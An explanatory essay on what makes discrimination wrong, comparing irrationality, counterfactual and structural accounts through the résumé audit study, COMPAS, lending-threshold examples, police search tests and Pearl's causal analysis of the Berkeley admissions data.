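# Wrongful discrimination as irrational decision-making or as racial stratification, and what each view asks of fairness measures

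## Equal résumés, unequal callbacks: the background

Wrongful discrimination means treating people differently, in a morally wrong way, on the basis of a socially important trait such as race or sex. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists largely agree on the clear cases but disagree about what makes them wrong. This disagreement matters in practice because anyone who tests a hiring procedure or a risk-scoring algorithm for discrimination has to decide what to count. In debating racial discrimination, scholars have repeatedly returned to one experiment on employers in Boston and Chicago.

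### The résumé experiment

Ordinary survey data cannot show whether employers treat equally qualified Black and white applicants differently, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore answered newspaper job advertisements with applications from fictitious people. This type of experiment is called an audit study: researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a sign of race and compare the responses.

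Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They adapted real résumés from job-search sites, removing the names and moving careers between cities so that a Boston work history became a Chicago one. They chose new first names from 1970s Massachusetts birth certificates, picking those far more common among Black people than white people, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that people did not read as expected. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

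Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, or about once for every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45% of the time, or about once for every 15. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight more years of experience. The ratio between the two callback rates was almost identical in the two cities, and the gap was no smaller at firms that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers.

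Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.50% to 10.79%, but for Black-sounding names only from 6.19% to 6.70%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In that comparison, the researchers used their own judgement to decide which résumés were stronger. When they instead ranked the résumés with a statistical model of what employers respond to, a better résumé raised the rate from 5.37% to 8.60% for Black-sounding names and from 7.18% to 13.60% for white-sounding names. The safer conclusion is that better credentials helped Black applicants, but less than they helped white applicants.

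The experiment has limits, most of which Bertrand and Mullainathan point out themselves. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it tested only one way of finding work, newspaper advertisements. A name may also suggest social class as well as race, and the Black-sounding women's names they used did come from families with less schooling than the Black average. But if class were driving the result, names from better-educated families should have done better, and they did not. Babies named Leroy had less-educated mothers than babies named Jamal, yet Leroy got callbacks 9.4% of the time and Jamal 6.6%. This points away from class, but the evidence is weak because there were so few résumés per name.

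Much larger audits have since confirmed the gap, but found it to be smaller. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found that a Black-sounding name cut the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average reply rate for Black-sounding names. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. At the car retailer AutoNation, presumed white applicants heard back 43% more often than presumed Black applicants, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*.

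### What the employers did wrong

An audit measures a gap in callbacks but doesn't show why recruiters treated the applicants differently. Economists usually offer one of two explanations. In taste-based discrimination, employers treat a group worse out of dislike, even when doing so hurts their business. In statistical discrimination, employers use group membership to predict a relevant trait they cannot observe directly, such as a skill not listed on the résumé.

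Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that neither explanation fitted their results well. Employers who dislike Black workers lose more by rejecting a strong candidate than a weak one, so they should discriminate less as credentials improve. Employers who guess at skills from race should find a certificate especially informative when it comes from an applicant they had doubted. Some statistical models do predict the pattern in the data if employers trust the same credential less when a Black applicant holds it, but many of the credentials on these résumés were easy to verify. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that recruiters with many résumés to get through might simply have stopped reading when they saw the name.

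Suppose the motive were known. It would still be a further question what made the treatment wrong, and there are three main answers.

On the irrationality account, the employers decided on irrelevant grounds. Their legitimate aim was to find someone who could do the job, and a first name has no bearing on that.

On the counterfactual account, the wrong is that race caused the worse outcome. The same applicant would have received a callback if they had been white.

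On the structural account, the employers took part in a racial hierarchy. By passing over Lakisha and Jamal, they followed and helped maintain the social practices that rank Black people below white people.

All three imply that the employers in this experiment acted wrongly, but they differ on other cases, such as an employer with accurate statistics about group differences or a rule that never mentions race.

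### Differential treatment, wrongful discrimination and the law

In its most basic sense, to discriminate is to treat people differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a slightly fuller definition, on which to discriminate is to disadvantage someone because of a trait they have. Discrimination in this sense is not wrong by definition, and this leaves open which traits count. One popular answer is that the trait must be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Race, sex and religion are salient in this way, while eye colour and star signs hardly are.

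An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observed that anyone who treats Black people differently from white people also treats white people differently from Black people. Yet only one of the two groups in the résumé experiment has a complaint. A theory of wrongful discrimination therefore has to explain what, besides the difference in treatment, gives that group its complaint.

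US law also distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Kline and colleagues classify the audit results as disparate treatment. They say that employers whose replies depend on an applicant's perceived race have at least nominally violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whether they acted out of dislike or on a statistical guess. They add that an audit on its own might not win a lawsuit but could help investigators decide where to look. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. For example, an employer might hire only people with a high-school diploma in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished school. The rule doesn't mention race, and the employer may never have thought about race, but Black applicants lose out more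 often. Philosophers usually call such cases indirect discrimination.

### What a fairness measure is

When a computer program does the sorting, people often test it with a fairness measure, a mathematical condition that a decision system must meet to count as fair. These measures use up to four elements. The inputs are the facts about a person that go into the system. The score is the number or label the system computes from them, the decision is what someone does based on the score, and the outcome is what happens later.

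The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a dispute about it. COMPAS calculates a risk rating from answers to a questionnaire that does not include race, and officials use the rating in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another test, calibration, COMPAS treated the groups equally, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

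Both findings can be true at once, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 80% of those flagged in each group reoffend. A flag is therefore equally predictive in both groups. But the tool has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Soon after the ProPublica article, computer scientists proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can satisfy calibration and also make its errors equally often in both.

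A simpler measure, statistical parity, ignores outcomes and is met when the same share of each group gets the favourable decision. The résumé experiment does not exactly fit any of these patterns. It has inputs and a decision but no outcome, because fictitious applicants never start work, so it cannot be used to check calibration. It compares employers' decisions on résumés that are identical except for the name.

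### Where the dispute comes from

By the late 2010s some computer scientists wanted definitions of fairness that did the same. Lily Hu, now at Yale University, described the shift in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), the first of two essays for the online magazine Phenomenal World. She wrote that early work on algorithmic fairness drew on disparate impact lawsuits. In such a case the plaintiff first shows that a practice, such as a hiring test, burdens a racial minority more. The company replies that the test selects for qualities relevant to its business. The plaintiff can then propose another test that serves the business as well with less disparity. If there is none, the court must in theory weigh the disparity against the business purpose. Researchers turned this procedure into many parity measures and a trade-off between "fairness" and "efficiency".

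Parity measures record correlations, and a correlation with race can mislead in two ways. A feature may correlate with race without causing the outcome of interest, as zip codes did when lenders used them to deny services to Black applicants. A gap between groups may also be caused by something other than race, so a system might look discriminatory when it isn't. The newer approach was to test directly whether race causes the decision. It led to several definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another racial group. The résumé experiment seemed to offer a practical way to test whether race causes a decision.

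Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that courts and social scientists are wrong to define discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race and nothing else. (The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.) She objected to the usual account of how audit studies produce evidence of discrimination, without denying that they can.

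Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from constructivism about race, the view that social and historical practices, not biology, create racial categories. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law, segregated housing and schooling, and the hoarding of good jobs shaped the categories "Black" and "white" and made skin colour and other features signs of them. Categories with this history are still real. Most social scientists accept some version of constructivism, according to research by Ann Morning that Kohler-Hausmann cites, while the biological view remains common among undergraduates and the wider public.

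Racial stratification, a closely related idea, is the patterned ranking of racial groups in resources, opportunity and standing, which institutions and everyday practice maintain. The sociologists Tukufu Zuberi and Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, write, "Racial stratification is real, but biology is not its root cause." At the time of the résumé experiment, for example, Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed, and those in work earned nearly 25% less. Kohler-Hausmann concluded that discrimination has to be defined by reference to what the racial categories are and what is unjust about acting on them.

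Hu brought the criticism to computer science. Her first essay, published on 11 October 2019, argued that the counterfactual test treats race as a surface trait and so turns wrongful discrimination into a kind of irrationality. *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), published six days later, examined more elaborate causal methods, which also count some of the ways race shapes a person's schooling and work history before any employer sees the résumé. Hu considered these methods a real advance but doubted that causal reasoning could supply the moral judgements they depend on.

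Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later co-wrote *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, which criticizes how researchers measure the effect of perceived race and how they commonly equate that effect with disparate treatment. Some defenders of the causal approach reply that signals of race can be causes even if race itself is hard to isolate. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race is socially constructed and try to show that it can still be modelled as a cause of worse treatment. They argue that audit studies, many algorithmic fairness criteria and US discrimination law all rely on this notion of race as a cause.

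## Discrimination as irrational decision-making

Hu meant the comparison with irrationality as a criticism. But economists had worked with a similar idea since the 1950s, and several widely used fairness measures are easiest to justify if the irrationality account is right.

### Becker's employer

The economist Gary Becker published *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957 and later summarized his approach in an encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*. Most earlier writers had explained discrimination as the exploitation of minorities by majorities, but Becker started from how competition should affect wages. If Black workers earn less than their work is worth, any employer who cares only about money can profit by hiring them. Employers should then compete for these workers until their pay matches their productivity. If underpayment persists in a competitive market, some people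 must care about something besides money. Becker called this motive a taste for discrimination, a willingness to give up income to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group.

Suppose two applicants would each produce $25 of value an hour, but the Black applicant will work for $18 and the white applicant for $20. An employer who hires the white applicant pays an extra $2 an hour to avoid hiring the Black applicant. Becker measured the strength of a prejudice by how much money a person will give up to act on it. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, restates the idea by saying that the employer acts as if the equally productive Black worker cost more.

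An economist wouldn't necessarily call this employer irrational, since the employer is buying something they want. To call the decision irrational, we have to set that taste aside and ask how well the decision serves the legitimate aim of the business. Rose notes that deciding what ought to matter to an employer usually takes a moral claim as well as an economic one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that Becker's definition includes employers who avoid a group because they are ignorant of how productive its members are, as well as those who hate the group.

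Becker thought that the amount of discrimination in a market depends on more than the average level of prejudice. A small minority may find enough work with the least prejudiced employers, while a larger one also has to look for jobs with more prejudiced employers. Wage rules matter too, because if a law or a union keeps minority pay from falling, an employer loses no money by refusing to hire from the minority. Becker expected competition to weaken discrimination but admitted that it had not ended it, and he gave the position of Black Americans as a clear example.

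In the early 1970s, Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps developed the theory of statistical discrimination, in which the employer has no such distaste and uses group membership only to predict productivity. Car insurers do something similar when they charge men more because men have more accidents. This employer expects to make money by discriminating, whereas Becker's employer loses money by it.

This difference is decisive on the irrationality account, because an employer who relies on false or needlessly crude statistics makes a mistake, while one who uses accurate statistics along with everything else they know does not. Philosophers dispute whether avoiding that mistake makes the treatment acceptable. Arrow later doubted how much economics could explain about discrimination. In *What Has Economics to Say about Racial Discrimination?* (1998), he observed that discrimination occurs in marriage,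 housing and social relations as well as wages, and that its pervasiveness "must give us pause".

### Rationality in US discrimination law

According to the legal scholar Robert Post, US courts have reasoned similarly. His lecture *Prejudicial Appearances* (2000) begins with a proposal that the city council of Santa Cruz, California, considered in 1992. The "purple hair ordinance", as the press called it, would have banned discrimination based on personal appearance. Its author defended it as a rule that employers should hire the best-qualified person. Post thought this defence expressed the usual logic of American discrimination law. Courts assume that race and sex almost never bear on a legitimate purpose, so they ask employers to act as though workers had neither and to judge only their ability to do the job.

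Post finds this logic in several parts of employment law. An employer accused of disparate treatment needs a legitimate reason for the decision, and the most convincing reasons are usually commercial. An employer may openly hire by sex only where sex relates to the essence of the business. The leading disparate impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma for promotion and so excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with job performance, and it treated the company's motive as irrelevant. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the same racial disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

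Post's clearest example of this view is the orchestra audition. Since the 1970s, American orchestras have had musicians audition behind a screen, sometimes with a rug to muffle footsteps that might reveal the player's sex. The number of women in orchestras rose greatly. The screen hides irrelevant traits and leaves only the sound, so the fairer procedure is also better at finding good violinists. Post argues that people who think of discrimination this way come to see any arrangement that serves its purpose efficiently as non-discriminatory.

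Post describes this "dominant conception" to criticize it. He acknowledges that the law does not forbid irrational decisions as such, and he doubts that courts actually ignore race and sex. One of his examples is an armoured car company that asked for permission to hire only men as guards, arguing that customers would feel less secure with women and take their business elsewhere. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission refused in 1969, saying that the company had no evidence that women were unfit for the job. But the company had claimed only that hiring women would drive customers away, and if it was right, excluding them made business sense.

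A defender of the irrationality account can reply that Becker counted customers' tastes as discrimination too. But the prejudice is then the customers', and the defender still has to explain why the employer should bear the cost of resisting it. The defender has to add that satisfying a prejudice is not a legitimate aim, even when doing so is profitable.

### What recommends the view

Despite this difficulty, the account has the advantage that it does not depend on a theory of race. A lender who turns away people who would repay makes the same mistake whether races are biological kinds, social categories or something else, so people who disagree about race can still agree on how to test the lender. Kohler-Hausmann regards this neutrality as a fault. She argues that anyone who rejects constructivism cannot distinguish discrimination from inefficiency or from unjust distribution in general.

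In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch argues that people who explain discrimination by pointing to historically disadvantaged groups first need a standard for telling which inequalities are unjust. Without one, they explain discrimination circularly, as the wrongful treatment of groups that suffer discrimination.

The irrationality account also protects everyone on the same terms. Scoring programs combine many features, so they sort people into very specific groups, such as people who move house often and hold several credit cards. Nobody thinks of these people as a social group, and they may have no history of mistreatment, but Hinsch points out that a bad score can still harm them unfairly. On this account, they have the same complaint as anyone else whom a lender misjudges.

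Hinsch thinks discrimination involves more than bad reasoning. In his view, one sexist employer acting alone treats women unfairly, but the specific wrong of discrimination arises only when many employers do the same and the burdens accumulate. His work supports the irrationality account mainly as a view about procedures.

Defining discrimination as a departure from what a legitimate aim requires also has practical appeal, because researchers can work out what the aim requires and look for departures.

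### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $1,500 when a borrower defaults. If an applicant has a probability *p* of repaying, the expected profit from the loan is 1,000*p* − 1,500(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.6. A lender with purely commercial aims should therefore approve everyone above 0.6 and no one below it. The applicant's race is irrelevant to this calculation, except perhaps as evidence about *p*.

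Corbett-Davies and Goel prove the general version. If right and wrong decisions have the same costs and benefits for every person, and the risk estimates are accurate, applying a single risk threshold to everyone produces the best decision in each case. For bail, the threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice what detention costs, a judge should detain people whose risk is 50% or more. A judge or lender who sets a stricter threshold for one group gives something up to do so, as Becker's employer does.

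The lender now considers two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 70 people have a 0.8 chance of repaying and 30 have a 0.4 chance. In group B, 40 people have a 0.8 chance and 60 have a 0.4 chance. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 70 | 40 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 56 | 32 |
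| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 12 | 24 |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate among all who would repay | 82% | 57% |

The lender's scores satisfy calibration because, in both groups, 80% of people who score 0.8 repay and 40% of people who score 0.4 do. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, holds that calibration within each group is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. If the same score meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in another, its value as evidence would depend on the applicant's group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) links this to thresholds. If a lender scores group B's applicants too low, a threshold of 0.6 is in effect a higher threshold for them, even though the rule is the same for both groups.

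Hu has challenged Hedden's argument. A score that is calibrated for groups A and B may not be calibrated for other groups to which the same people belong, and only a perfectly accurate score could be calibrated for all of them. She concludes that a score calibrated for one pair of groups does not really mean the same thing for everyone who has it.

Hinsch prefers a related measure, equal predictive values, which applies to decisions rather than scores. It requires favourable and unfavourable predictions to each be equally reliable in every group. The lender passes this test too, since in each group 80% of approved applicants repay and 60% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Hinsch calls this the only formal test of whether a scoring procedure is fair. It can detect, for example, a hiring test that predicts job performance less well for women than for men, perhaps because there are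 fewer data on successful women, and so makes more mistakes about women.

Calibration alone is too weak to rule out discrimination. Suppose the two groups live in separate neighbourhoods and the lender ignores everything about applicants except their address. Everyone in group A then gets a score of 0.68, the average for their neighbourhood, and everyone in group B gets 0.56. These scores are perfectly calibrated. Yet with the same threshold of 0.6, the lender now approves all of group A and rejects all of group B, including the 40 people who were good prospects. Corbett-Davies and Goel note the similarity to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

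On the irrationality account, the lender went wrong by throwing away relevant information, which cut its expected profit from $55,000 to $20,000. The account requires lenders to apply a single threshold to the best available estimates, and calibration is only one sign that a lender has done so.

The best estimates may need to account for a protected trait. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A judge who relied on these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this taste-based discrimination against women, although the score ignores sex. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. The irrationality account therefore supports revealing people's sex here, although it supported hiding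 it in Post's orchestra example.

### COMPAS and the impossibility results

The lender treats people with equal prospects equally, but someone in group B could still object that, as the last row of the table shows, it approves 82% of the people in group A who would repay and only 57% of those in group B. ProPublica made the same kind of complaint about COMPAS, on behalf of defendants who did not reoffend. The developers of COMPAS replied that this measure was flawed and that the right test was equal predictive values, which the tool passed.

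In the loan example, the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The gap appears because more of group B's applicants fall below the threshold. Since 40% of the people below it would repay, group B also has more applicants who would repay but fall below the threshold.

A short calculation shows why no adjustment can remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that would repay, known as its base rate. Let *T* be the share of repayers whom the lender approves, *F* the share of defaulters whom it approves, and *V* the share of approved applicants who repay. By definition,

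*V* = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*),

which rearranges to

*F* / *T* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*].

If *V* is the same in both groups but *b* is different, the right-hand side differs between the groups, so *F* and *T* cannot both be equal across them. In the example, *V* is 0.8 in each group, but *b* is 0.68 in group A and 0.56 in group B, so *F*/*T* is 0.53 in group A and 0.32 in group B. The exception is when *V* is 1, meaning that no approved applicant defaults. If rejections must also be equally reliable in both groups, the lender needs perfect predictions.

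The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved this kind of result for yes-or-no predictions, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one for scores. Outside special cases, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across groups among both repayers and defaulters. The loan example also illustrates this, since repayers have an average score of 0.73 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

The lender could equalize the approval rate among repayers in two ways. It could approve about 35 of the applicants in group B who have a 0.4 chance of repaying. It would expect to lose $17,500 on these loans, and about 21 of the 35 borrowers would default and face fees and damaged credit. The share of approved applicants in group B who repay would fall from 80% to 61%. Alternatively, the lender could reject about 21 good applicants from group A. In both cases it would treat two people with the same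 prospects differently because of their group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures this difference in treatment by comparing a system's decisions with those that a single threshold would produce. The measure is zero only when all the decisions match.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find the impossibility results less troubling than they look, because they see them as conflicts between poorly chosen criteria rather than as a limit on how fair an algorithm can be. Hinsch argues that error rates are the wrong measure of fairness because they describe people whose outcomes are already known, whereas a lender needs a score because it doesn't know who will repay. In his example, an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb can work out his own risk of a false alarm from the error rate, but the security staff don't know whether he is carrying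 one and have to act on their own evidence. Hinsch defended error rates as a measure of fairness in 2023 but now says he was mistaken.

His argument is persuasive about what a decision-maker can reasonably do at the time. It is less persuasive as a response to the 24 people in group B who would have repaid, and he agrees that unequal error rates can raise a question of justice, though not one about the procedure. His defence also assumes that the base rates are accurate. COMPAS's critics and developers could count only recorded offences, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor crimes. If they are right, a tool trained on arrests may exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose and still appear to satisfy calibration when researchers check it against arrests.

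### Outcome tests and the margin

An outside researcher rarely knows a lender's estimates, so they can't work out its threshold directly. Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably been approving only exceptional minority applicants. Unlike a comparison of approval rates, this test doesn't require the researcher to know everything the lender saw in each application.

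The outcome test works properly only for borrowers at the margin, those the lender only just approved. Data usually show the average for all borrowers, which can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. An outcome test would suggest that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same standard to everyone.

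This problem also affects equal predictive values. If the stronger applicants in group A had a 0.9 chance of repaying instead of 0.8, the lender would approve the same people, but 90% of approved applicants would repay in group A and 80% in group B. The procedure would now look unfair by Hinsch's measure, even though nothing would have changed by the single-threshold standard. The single threshold fits the irrationality account better, because closing this gap by changing approvals would require the lender to turn down profitable loans or make unprofitable ones.

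Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test to deal with the problem. It uses a statistical model to estimate the spread of suspicion among drivers and the level at which officers decide to search, based on how often officers search each group and how often they find something. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. Officers searched 5.4% of the Black drivers they stopped and found contraband in 29% of those searches. For white drivers, the figures were 3.1% and 32%. The model estimated that the average search threshold was 15% for white drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. On these estimates, officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers, which is a larger bias than the similar success rates for Black and white drivers might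 suggest.

In Raleigh the two tests pointed in opposite directions. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so an outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers at 6% suspicion and white drivers at 9%, which suggests bias against Black drivers. The researchers think the threshold test is probably right. Searches of Black drivers were more often prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed unusually often, which would raise the average success rate for Black drivers whatever threshold officers applied to them.

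These estimates depend on the mathematical shape that the model assumes for the distribution of suspicion, and they could reflect influences on the threshold other than race. If officers searched more readily at night, for example, and stopped more Black drivers at night, the test could indicate bias where there was none. The test also detects only taste-based discrimination. Officers who applied equal thresholds but used race as evidence of guilt would pass it, even though US law forbids using race that way in most situations.

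### A lender that makes no mistakes

In the final case, the lender can foresee exactly who will repay. It gives those people a score of 1 and everyone else 0, and approves 68 applicants from group A and 56 from group B. The scores are calibrated, and one threshold applies to everyone. Every approved borrower repays, so predictive values are equal and an outcome test shows no evidence of discrimination. Even ProPublica's measure is satisfied, because the lender makes no errors in either group.

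The lender would also pass these tests if it approved 95 people from group A and 5 from group B, so long as those were the people who would repay. None of the results depends on why group B repays less often. Its members might have lower wages because employers discriminate against them, or less wealth because earlier lenders refused loans to their parents.

Becker kept this kind of disadvantage separate from discrimination in the market. He estimated that perhaps more than half of Black Americans' economic disadvantage came from what they brought to the market, above all from less and worse schooling. In 1960, Black men aged 25 to 64 averaged less than 8 years of schooling, and white men more than 10.5. Becker recognized that past and present discrimination had helped cause such differences, but by his definition an employer who pays people what their work is worth does not discriminate.

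Defenders of the single threshold accept that it may not be enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a bank might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run by setting different standards for different groups, and the economist Maximilian Kasy has argued for judging algorithms by their effect on inequality. Hinsch agrees that a fair procedure can leave unjust inequality in place, but he treats this as a separate problem of distributive justice, which calls for redistribution and other direct remedies as well as fair procedures.

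## Discrimination as an effect of race: the counterfactual account

On the counterfactual account, a rejected loan applicant has a complaint of discrimination if they would have got the loan had they been of another race. This can be true even if the lender predicts every default correctly, because race may explain why some applicants would default.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), an expert panel of the US National Research Council wrote that to measure discrimination, researchers have to work out what would have happened to a nonwhite person if that person had been white. The panel illustrates this with *The Sneetches*, a children's book by Dr. Seuss in which Sneetches with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that plain-bellied Sneetches do not, and a machine can add or remove a star. Anyone could therefore compare how the same Sneetch fares with and without a star. In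 a footnote, the panel concedes that a society with such machines could not sustain a deep inequality, because everyone in the lower group would get a star. People cannot change race so easily, which helps a racial hierarchy last and also prevents researchers from seeing how one person would fare as a member of two races.

Statisticians treat estimating the effect of race as a missing-data problem. Each job applicant has two potential outcomes, one as a Black applicant and one as a white applicant, and the effect of race is the difference between them. Researchers see only one of the two, but random assignment lets them estimate the average difference. In the résumé experiment, the average difference in callback rates was 3.2 percentage points. Researchers cannot tell from the experiment which applicants would have heard back under another name.

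The National Research Council panel acknowledged that this difference is strictly an effect of race, which it chose to read as a sign of discrimination. Its full definition of discrimination is also wider than the counterfactual test, because it includes treatment based on inadequately justified factors other than race if that treatment disadvantages a racial group.

Much of the account's appeal lies in ordinary language. If someone lost a job because of their race, we assume that they would have got it otherwise. A US federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). The court's central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same". (Legal scholars do not regard the decision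 as a major one, as Hu noted in Phenomenal World.)

Some decisions are also wrongful under the counterfactual account but not under the irrationality account. An employer who turns away Black applicants based on accurate statistics may be reasoning well, but those applicants would have done better if they had been white. Under the counterfactual account, an investigator does not need to know the employer's motive or decide which business aims are legitimate.

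A causal test is meant to separate the effect of race from the effects of whatever accompanies it. Hu, in Phenomenal World (2020), described how researchers look for an effect of race beyond existing racial disparities in housing, education and health, and treat that effect as their estimate of discrimination. To find it, they need a way to change race in a model while leaving other things alone.

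### Causal models and the do-operation

Pearl developed the framework that most of this research uses. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and of background factors that the model does not explain. For university admissions, let *S* be an applicant's sex, *D* the department they apply to and *A* the university's decision. A simple model has two equations:

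*D* = *f*(*S*, *U*₁)

*A* = *g*(*S*, *D*, *U*₂)

*U*₁ stands for everything besides sex that leads someone to choose a department, and *U*₂ for everything else that affects the decision. Researchers often draw the model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, here from sex to department and from both sex and department to decision. The equations run only from cause to effect, so applying to another department could change the decision, but a different decision would not change where the person had applied.

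Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value. Pearl writes do(*D* = maths) for the intervention that makes everyone apply to the maths department. The other equations are assumed to stay the same. This assumption is called modularity, and critics reject it for race and sex.

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. The share of maths applicants who get in describes only people who chose maths, while the share who would get in under do(*D* = maths) describes everyone, including people who would never have chosen it. The National Research Council's panel gives the example of smoking. Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some people's genes might dispose them both to smoke and to get the disease. If he had been right, making people smoke would not have given them cancer. Studies of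 identical twins in which only one smoked ruled out his explanation.

### The Berkeley case and direct effects

In autumn 1973, 12,763 people applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at each department separately and found that the gap disappeared. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

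Data for the six largest departments show the pattern. The figures come from DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*.

| Department | Applicants | Share who were women | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
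| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, according to the University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*. But only departments C and E admitted men at a higher rate than women, and the gap in each was at most four points.

Pearl explains that sex can affect admission in two ways. It can influence the decision directly, or through the choice of department, which also influences the decision. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when sex changes and everything else that could affect the outcome stays fixed. He thinks discrimination cases are about this effect. Employers accused of sex discrimination in hiring have to answer only for the direct influence of sex on the decision, not for its influence on applicants' qualifications.

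"Stays fixed" can mean two things. For the *controlled* direct effect, the researcher picks a value and gives it to everyone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe it as making everyone apply to the maths department, then comparing the results when everyone writes "male" on the form with the results when everyone writes "female". This gives one answer per department. For the *natural* direct effect, people apply where they would have applied anyway and only the sex that the department sees is different:

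*NDE* = E[*A*(female, *D*(male))] − E[*A*(male)]

Here E means the average, and *D*(male) is the department a person would choose as a man. The formula compares how men actually fare with how they would fare if departments treated their applications as women's.

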